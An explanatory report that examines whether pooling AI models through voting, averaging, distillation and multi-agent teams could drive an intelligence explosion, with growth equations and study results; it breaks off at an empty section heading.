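# Evidence for and against an intelligence explosion from combined intelligences

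## What counts as an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which intelligence is used to create more intelligence, faster and faster, until the result far surpasses its makers. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s, when he described a machine that designs a better machine. Other writers look for the same effect in groups, such as panels of AI models that vote on an answer, teams of AI agents (models that take many steps with tools to complete a task), scientific communities and whole economies. All of these are forms of pooling, which means having several minds, models or copies of one model work on the same problem or project. Some people hope, and others fear, that a group that thinks better than its members could go on to build a better group.

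Whether an intelligence explosion has ever happened depends heavily on how it is defined. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write that in a very real sense the explosion "is already here", in reasoning models that debate with themselves and in people who work alongside AI agents. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for AI capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, which nobody has seen.

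### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed the argument into two sentences. Taken apart, it has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
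4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and the step would repeat.
5. The repeated steps would amount to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good did not explicitly say that machines would repeatedly design better machines, but he said an intelligence explosion would unquestionably occur. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

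Good's argument is fairly safe up to the point where a machine designs a better one, but it also needs that step to keep repeating. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, analyzed the repetition as a chain of systems, each built by the one before. For the chain to reach superintelligence, a gain in intelligence must always bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It fails if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. It also fails if returns diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in one generation is followed by 5 percent in the next, 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on. In that case there is no explosion, because intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level, even though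 every machine designs a better one, as Good required.

In 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since making human brains the usual way is easier. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the factor of two. He expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with a great many units working at once, and thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. Combination was therefore part of the idea from the start, but only as a way to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and the explosion depends on what that machine does next.

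### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Talk about combined intelligence tends to slide between three claims.

The pooling claim is that a group gets better results than one member working alone. A comparison between the group and its best member can support this claim if both do the same tasks with the same total computing power. One good experiment can settle the question for one kind of task.

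The improvement claim is that the pooled system can improve its successor. High scores are not enough to establish this. A jury, for example, may reach sounder verdicts than any of its jurors without helping to create better juries. To test the claim, researchers would have to build two successors with the same staff, money and hardware, one with the system's help and one without, and see whether the assisted one was better or finished sooner. Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. The term covers improvement at any speed, including Chalmers's dwindling chain.

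The acceleration claim is that improvement feeds back strongly enough for growth to keep speeding up. Evidence for it must show the growth rate rising over several rounds of improvement while outside inputs are held fixed. The inputs have to stay fixed because a company that triples its hardware every year will make fast progress with or without a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration as faster progress without growth in human labor or computing power supplied from outside.

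"Growth rate" is also ambiguous, because growth can be measured in absolute or percentage terms. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that a rise from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 is steady growth in percentage terms, although the second step is larger in absolute terms. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms. The acceleration claim is that the percentage rate increases, which is a much stronger claim than that growth is exponential.

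*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes pooling from feedback. Enlarging a collective on a fixed budget of resources produces a one-time gain, which friction between members eventually reduces. Gains compound only if specialization frees up resources that the collective then reinvests in itself. The report adds that in today's AI collectives, efficiency gains often come from working in parallel, and specialization is often superficial.

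*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates such a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The key number, k, was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. As the team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, the neutron level rose and then leveled off each time, because k was still below 1. At k = 1.0006, the level instead doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Gains from pooling resemble the plateaus, in that each addition raises the level without showing that the process has become self-sustaining. Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy, and the parallel is limited because the reactor kept doubling at a steady pace even above the threshold, whereas the acceleration claim requires doubling times to shrink.

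By these standards, Evans and colleagues mostly describe a history of pooling. They count the arrival of language, and of writing, law and bureaucracy, among the earlier intelligence explosions, each a new "socially aggregated unit of cognition". In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. The system was more intelligent than the scribe, which makes it a fair example of a group outperforming its member. Knowledge that accumulates over generations also gives some support to the improvement claim. But the essay gives no growth rates, and without them we can't distinguish a few large steps from a process that speeds itself up.

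### The growth equation

The acceleration claim is about rates, so it needs some mathematics, though no calculus. Let A stand for the level of a technology. In many recent models of AI, A is software efficiency: how much AI work a fixed stock of computing power can do. Write dA/dt for the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. The basic feedback model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is then

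dA/dt = kA^p

where the constant k sets the overall pace and the exponent p sets how strongly the present level of A drives further growth. Following a single doubling shows why p matters so much. Once A has doubled, the next doubling has twice as far to go. The speed has meanwhile risen by a factor of 2^p. So each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

- If p is below 1, the doublings get longer. A keeps growing without limit, but its percentage growth rate falls. With p = 0 the graph is a straight line.
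- If p equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant fraction. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

The case p = 2 matches a scenario that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 and that Chalmers retells. Computer speed doubles every two years, and then programs running on those computers take over chip design. Their first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the whole series is over within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a faster machine is not necessarily more intelligent.

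### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for technological progress in general, and most recent models of automated AI research start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labor and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The duplication parameter λ measures how strongly progress responds to more simultaneous effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work and interfere with one another. With λ = 0.5, doubling the staff raises the speed of progress by 41 percent. The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it, where the fish that are near the surface and easily fooled are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. If the number of researchers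 stays fixed, growth slows down because the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1.

Now let AI do all the research. The amount of research labor becomes the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software turns it into work, so L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When C is fixed, this becomes the simple growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1.

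*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the ratio r, known as the returns to research, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. If efficiency doubles, r is 1; if it quadruples, r is 2. Under full automation, doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same computers can do twice the work. When r is above 1, that larger workforce more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

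Sources use the letter r for different quantities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which this report calls p. This report's r and p both have their threshold at 1, so it is easy to miss that they are different quantities, but their values differ away from the threshold.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.25 and p is 1.1. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, times as long as the last, which is roughly 7 percent less time. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings take about 15 years in total. If β is 0.625 instead, r falls to 0.8 and each doubling takes about 9 percent longer than the one before. The table shows the calculations, with λ = 0.5 and a first doubling of one year in every row.

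| β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | First thousandfold gain | Second thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.875 | 9% longer | 15 years | 36 years |

The rows are hard to tell apart early on, because the first three doublings take 2.8 years in the top row and 3.3 years in the bottom row, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. This helps explain why careful researchers disagree about which row describes AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) judge that the feedback would probably outpace diminishing returns once research is fully automated, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate that current feedback loops are too weak.

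### Why full automation is not enough

In the equations, full automation only replaces L with C·A, and whether growth then accelerates still depends on λ and β. In the bottom row of the table, AI does all the research, yet each doubling takes longer than the one before. Good did not include this condition when he inferred an explosion from a machine that can design machines.

Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence as an example of the mistake. Besides diminishing returns, they point to bottlenecks, which are inputs that extra AI labor cannot replace, such as data or computing power for experiments. Their own test is whether the strengths of all the feedback loops add up to more than 1. The simple model has two loops. Existing technology affects further discovery directly, with strength 1 − β, and also supplies more AI labor, with strength λ, for a total of p. A bottleneck lowers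 AI labor's contribution, possibly partway through an acceleration.

Additional feedback loops can help progress accelerate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which higher economic output pays for more research, and progress in one research sector helps the others. A software loop too weak to accelerate alone might do so with that support. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, likewise conclude that automating research would speed up the economic transformation but might not produce it on its own.

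A loop with r below 1 could still be fast and dangerous. Eth and Davidson expect that by the time AI can automate all AI research, its combined output could equal that of millions of first-rate researchers. Suppose, more cautiously, that automation multiplied research effort a thousandfold overnight, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625. The growth rate would jump about 32-fold and then decline so gradually that software would have to improve a trillionfold before growth returned to its old rate. The trillion is only illustrative, since λ and β are unlikely to stay constant over such a range. Still, a large one-time jump followed by a long slowdown could change the world more than a weak acceleration would. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point with a one-time tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

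### Acceleration, explosion and singularity

Self-sustaining acceleration counts as an intelligence explosion only if it lasts long enough to yield gains far beyond those of ordinary progress. Thorstad notes that most advocates have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Acceleration can end well before it produces gains that large, as the example of world population suggests. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, growth so fast that it was projected to reach infinity by 2026 in a famous 1960 model. In the projections Thorstad cites, it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

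In the strict sense, a singularity occurs when a growth curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers notes that the term is also used more loosely, even for any technological change too rapid to foresee. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, so when a model has a singularity, the sensible conclusion is that some factor it omits must become dominant before that date.

Growth can be faster than exponential without ending in a singularity, although in the simple equation it always does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the counterexample dA/dt = A log A. Here the percentage growth rate rises by a fixed amount with every doubling of A, so each doubling is shorter than the last, and the hundredth takes about half as long as the fiftieth. But the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no upper limit.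 A therefore rises faster than any exponential but is still finite on every future date. Similarly, a quantity that grows 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the next and so on never becomes infinite. A singularity is also impossible if the time taken by one trip around the loop cannot shrink toward zero.

Shortening doubling times are evidence of acceleration. But measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without an assumption about the form of the growth equation.

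Whether progress looks explosive also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength. Intelligence has no natural unit, unlike software efficiency, which can be measured by the computing power needed for a given job. Researchers do not even agree on what to measure. François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

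## Combining answers by voting, averaging and repeated attempts

In the simplest form of pooling, several members work on the same problem separately, and a fixed rule merges their outputs. The rule can be a vote, an average, or a search for an attempt that passes a test. Such a group is called an ensemble. Commercial examples include xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro, which run several copies of a model on the same task, according to *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), a newsletter by the research group Epoch AI.

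### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result about voting in 1785. Suppose a group has to choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member picks the correct one with probability p, independently of the others, and the majority decides. If p is above one half, adding members makes the majority more likely to be right, and with enough members it is almost certain to be right. If p is below one half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best group size is one.

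If each member of a group is right 60 percent of the time and they err independently, a majority vote is right about 75 percent of the time with 11 members and 98 percent with 101. The members are no more accurate individually, but they tend to make mistakes on different questions, so the majority outvotes most mistakes.

Mistakes cancel out only if they are independent. Suppose 30 percent of the questions contain a trap. Each member is right 75 percent of the time on ordinary questions but only 25 percent of the time on trap questions, which still averages out to 60 percent. A large group gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trap question wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 70 percent.

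| Accuracy of each member | 1 member | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 75% on ordinary questions, 25% on traps | 60% | 69% | 70% |

### The correlation ceiling

Averages have a similar limit. Let n members each estimate some number. Each estimate has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it scatters), and any two estimates have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

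ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n

The second term shrinks as members join, but the first stays the same. With ρ = 0.3, the variance falls from σ² for one member to 0.37σ² for ten, and it can never fall below 0.3σ². Ten members therefore achieve 90 percent of the reduction that infinitely many would give. At any correlation below 1, n members achieve 1 − 1/n of the possible reduction, and the correlation determines how large that possible reduction is. Averaging does not reduce an error that all members share, such as a tendency to guess 10 percent too high.

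Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), the number of independent members that would do equally well. Ten members with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and infinitely many are equivalent to 3.3. Doubling the size of an ensemble halves the part of the variance that pooling can remove. Gains therefore slow as the ensemble grows, because each doubling adds twice as many members as the last but reduces the variance by half as much.

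### Bagging, boosting and the Netflix Prize

In bagging, an ensemble method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, each member trains on its own random resample of the data, and the members then vote or average their predictions. Resampling makes the members differ, which lowers ρ.

Boosting trains its members one after another, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that boosting can turn a method only slightly better than chance into a very accurate one, provided the method beats chance on every new mix of examples. Boosting is a little like Good's chain of machines in that each round builds on the last, but its members never get better at learning, because every round applies the same weak method. The correct labels also come from outside.

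In the Netflix Prize, gains from combining predictions became harder to achieve. In 2006 the company offered a million dollars for predictions of film ratings with 10 percent less error than its own system made. In 2007 a team cut the error by 8.43 percent by blending 107 sets of predictions. Reaching 10.06 percent took until 2009 and required several leading teams to merge. A rival coalition called The Ensemble matched the winning score but lost because it submitted 20 minutes later. Netflix used two of the 2007 algorithms but decided that the final blend was not worth the engineering effort.

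Averaging still helps when language models have little text to learn from. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens (word fragments) of web text but did not limit computing power. They trained several models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data, then averaged the predictions. The error above a fixed floor fell roughly as 1/K for K models, the same pattern as in the variance formula. Their best ensemble, with five models, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Better tuning accounts for much of that gain, since the best single model already matched the standard recipe with 2.09 times as much text. By these figures, averaging multiplied the gain by a further 1.8 or so and required at least five times as much training.

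The same team also trained copies of an existing model on mathematical text. Averaging four copies raised the mean benchmark score from 35.8 to 40.4 percent, and averaging eight added only another 0.2 points.

### Voting among one model's answers

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples many answers from the model and returns the most frequent one. This can be the right answer even if the model rarely gives it, as long as the wrong answers are spread across so many alternatives that each is rarer still.

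As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows mathematically that if this answer is wrong, the vote's accuracy on that question falls to zero, while the chance that at least one sample is right rises to 1. For example, if a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, the vote will almost always choose the wrong answer once there are enough samples.

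Voting often makes weak models less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it hurt small models on most of the hard science problems in its tests. Neither agreement among the samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which problems voting would hurt.

Voting has little left to fix when models are strong. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) points out that if a model solves 98 percent of a set of competition problems on the first try, one sample is enough for most of them. The remaining mistakes may also be more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected 74,944 samples from models with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, two separately drawn wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident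 answers, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after statistical correction.

### How alike different models' errors are

Polling different models would be a good remedy if their mistakes were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys that marked correct answers as wrong. More accurate models were also more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different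 companies and had different designs. Improving the individual models therefore seems to reduce the benefit of combining them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent ones. The panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8 percent, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli counted a judgment as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, but people disagree about many of the items, so some of the counted errors are debatable.

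Combining models' answers seems to help even less in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Unpredictable events surprise all forecasters, human or model, in the same direction, so they do not explain the gap.

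*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, with 84.3 percent of questions right against 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. That figure probably overstates what a better way of combining the answers could achieve, because with 15 models and a short list of options, some model will often pick the right one by luck.

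In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave models graduate-level science questions with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions. With it, there was no question that every model missed.

Chen's main point is that no rule for picking one of the models' answers, including voting, can be right on a question that every model gets wrong. All 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 percent, so no such rule could score above 94.8 percent. The best single model scored 83.6 percent. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true share that every model gets wrong could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The limit does not apply to models that work out a new answer together.

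Real votes fell well short of such ceilings. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored below the trio's best member, by 10 points on a hard benchmark and 2 points on easier ones. Two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated samples from the best single model by only about 2.7 points.

These studies identify the best member from scores on the same questions they use for the comparison. Someone without such scores may reasonably prefer a panel, because panels usually beat their average member. Voting therefore guards against choosing a weak member, but it doesn't make the group much smarter than its smartest member.

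### Finding a right answer and recognizing it

Repeated attempts pay off much better when something can check them. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1−p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent after 100 attempts and more than 99 percent after 500. Coverage is the average of this chance over a set of problems. A right answer that appears once in 500 attempts would lose any vote, but it is enough if a reliable test can identify it.

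In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix real software bugs and used each program's own tests to check the fixes. The model solved 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250 attempts, while the best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. If every bug had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The shortfall means the model had almost no chance of fixing many of the bugs, however often it tried.

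In competition mathematics, where no automatic checker was available, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But the accuracy of the final answer, chosen by majority voting or by models trained to score answers, improved at best from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. The model produced correct answers to nearly every problem, but these methods often failed to pick them out.

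So tasks gain most when their answers are easy to check reliably, as with formal proofs, programs with good tests, and puzzles or designs that a computer can score. Forecasts and matters of judgment gain least. In most research, checking an idea means running the experiment, which may take more resources than thinking of the idea.

The check used to pick out correct attempts has to be very reliable if those attempts are rare. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are correct, and the check passes all of them but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. About half of the attempts that pass are then wrong, and making more attempts does not change that proportion.

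Using a second model as the checker brings back the problem of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models on claims known to be true or false, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdicts. About half of these shared mistakes would have happened even if the models' errors had been independent, because each model makes a fair number of errors. Making the checker more accurate would therefore help more than making it less similar to the model it checks.

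Even a perfect check cannot help a model that never finds the answer. In 2025 Epoch AI took ten problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had failed to solve on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and gave the model 100 more tries at each, but it solved none. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that all the available runs of all models, taken together, would probably reach a limit below 70 percent. By June 2026 two newer models were each scoring about 87 percent on the benchmark's main tiers, according to the industry blog Digital Applied (2026). However, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the problems and removed 12 others that month, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so errors in the questions may explain part of the earlier limit.

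### Whether the gains feed back

The most direct way to turn better answers into a better model is distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another model or of an ensemble. Kim, Kotha and colleagues distilled eight models into a single model the size of one of them, which kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain and took an eighth of the compute to run. This supports the improvement claim for one round, because the ensemble produced a better successor.

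A feedback loop would need later rounds to work too. Researchers have mostly tested a simpler version, in which each student becomes the teacher of the next. *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018) reported that students consistently made fewer errors than teachers of identical design. But Yang, Xie and colleagues note in *Training Deep Neural Networks in Generations* (2018) that accuracy usually rises for a few generations, levels off and then falls. They followed an image classifier through four generations of students, and its accuracy went from 71.55 percent to 71.41, 72.30, 72.26 and 72.52.

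Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain why this should happen, at least in a simplified mathematical setting. Each round adds no new information about the task and restricts the student to simpler functions than its teacher could use. At first this restriction removes quirks that the teacher picked up from its particular training data. After too many rounds, the student is too simple to fit the real pattern.

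Averaging all the generations doesn't solve the problem either. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that such an ensemble did worse than an ensemble of models trained independently from scratch, presumably because successive generations resemble one another.

A more elaborate recent method did beat an independent ensemble. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved a long series of snapshots of a language model during training, taught each one partly from its predecessor, and combined them with learned weights. After 256 passes through the data, the combination did as well as a reference model would with about 12 times as much text, compared with about 10 times for an independent ensemble. Returns diminished with further training. Going to 960 passes, nearly four times as many, raised the figure only to 12.9, a gain of about 8 percent, and very long chains produced worse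 snapshots toward the end.

Extra rounds also added little in *Ask to Distill* (2026), where a small model learned programming from a larger one. Two further rounds, each with newly generated questions, gained 0.44 points in total. The teacher stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test a teacher that improves along with its student. None of these experiments ran many rounds of building an ensemble, distilling it, and building a new ensemble from the improved students.

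In *TTRL* (2025), a model answers each question many times and then trains on its majority answer as if it were correct. This can improve the model, but *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training pushes it toward complete certainty in its most common answer, whether right or wrong. Once all the samples agree, the vote provides no further training signal. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), there is generally no way to detect a biased majority without outside information.

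A reliable checker supplies that outside information. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a standard way of training models now relies on repeated sampling with a checker. The model makes many attempts, the checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A problem the model once solved in one attempt out of a hundred can become one it usually solves the first time, and problems previously out of reach may then start to yield an occasional success. This is a feedback loop, but it needs a steady supply of checkable problems at the edge of the model's ability, because a pass-or-fail check gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

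## Dividing work among many AI agents

In a multi-agent system, agents work on different parts of a job and exchange messages, much as people do in a company, whereas each member of an ensemble tackles the whole problem. The finished product can therefore contain more work than any one agent did, which can't be achieved by voting on an ensemble's answers. But splitting up the job, keeping the agents informed and fitting the pieces together also takes effort.

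### How a team of agents works

A typical system goes through five steps:

1. A coordinating agent, often called an orchestrator, reads the task and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Each worker agent receives one of these, along with instructions and tools such as a search engine or a code editor.
3. The workers report their findings to the coordinator, to one another, or both.
4. The coordinator merges the results.
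5. The coordinator checks the merged result, for example by running tests, and sends faulty parts back.

Anthropic's Claude Research divides work roughly this way, with a lead agent, several search agents and a citation agent. According to Epoch AI, it scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. Much of the gain came from the extra tokens. A single agent might not have used them as well, because models make more mistakes when they have to keep track of very long texts, and splitting the work gives each agent a shorter text.

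The drawback of dividing work is that each agent sees only its own part and whatever the others tell it, whereas a single agent can see everything it has read and done. Messages leave out details, and an agent may not know which ones another agent will need.

### Amdahl's law and the cost of messages

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that a job can never take less time than the part of it that has to happen in sequence. If a share s of the work is serial and n agents divide the rest evenly, the speed-up over one agent is

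1 / (s + (1−s)/n)

Suppose 5 percent of a job is serial, meaning it can't be split among agents. Ten agents then finish the job 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 agents 16.8 times and 10,000 agents 19.96 times. No number of agents can finish it more than 20 times as fast, because the serial part alone takes a twentieth of the original time. For a team of agents, the serial part includes deciding how to split the job, waiting for a result that the next step depends on, and combining the results at the end.

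Amdahl's law leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. If every agent can write to every other, a team of n agents has n(n−1)/2 pairs that can communicate, which is 28 pairs for 8 agents, 496 for 32 and about 50 million for 10,000. Fred Brooks, who had managed software development at IBM, used the same count in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding people to a late software project makes it later.

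Sending all messages through a coordinator reduces the connections to one per worker, but the coordinator then has to read everything. Suppose reading one worker's report takes 0.1 percent of the time a single agent would need for the whole job, and 5 percent of the work is serial, as before. The speed-up then peaks at about 9 times with 31 agents and drops to about 6 times with 100, while a team of 1,000 is slower than one agent working alone. Adding layers of intermediate coordinators would help, though each layer adds another round of summarizing.

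### Controlled comparisons

These formulas are about speed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether teams also produce better results. It compares teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of steps, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

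The researchers tried four structures. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or holding a vote. Centralized teams had a coordinator. In decentralized teams, all agents discussed the task with one another, and hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

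| Task | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, centralized teams scored 63.1 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for a single agent. One agent on a team could read regulatory filings while others researched different aspects of the same company. A single agent worked through sources one at a time and ran out of steps before it had researched enough of them.

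The Minecraft tasks have no such parts. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages about the other two jobs.

Both sets of coding tasks used only 20 problems per combination, so differences of 2 percent mean little. It is clearer that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks, although office tasks, where it solved 62.9 percent, were a mild exception. As with voting, a group adds less when its members are stronger.

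Coordination also added overhead relative to a single agent's run, from 58 percent in independent teams to 515 percent in hybrid ones. Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralized teams amplified them only 4.4 times because a coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the final result. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

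*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of agents from one to eight. The agents in each group ran on the same model but had different invented personalities and areas of expertise. They took turns commenting on an exam question for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and then the first agent gave the answer. For larger models, accuracy often rose with the first few added agents, then fell as more joined. Smaller models did worse in groups than alone.

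Performance may have declined because the conversation got too long. To test this, Li and colleagues added meaningless filler so that the text had the same length for every group size. Accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.78 percent with two agents to 72.55 percent with four, then fell to 64.71 percent with eight. Length alone therefore does not explain the pattern, but the evidence for the pattern is thin. Each group answered 17 questions three times, getting 31, 37 and 33 of 51 answers right, so the decline from four agents to eight was only four answers. The models also date from 2024. Shaw's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes another experiment in which performance peaked and then declined.

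Group size affects token use as well as accuracy. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), teams of 1 to 32 agents developed eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, partly because each agent had a smaller share of a fixed job. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, and beyond about eight agents it grew faster than the number of agents. The study's token counts don't measure the quality of the applications, so the team size that used the fewest tokens per agent may not be the best one.

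### A software team that kept improving

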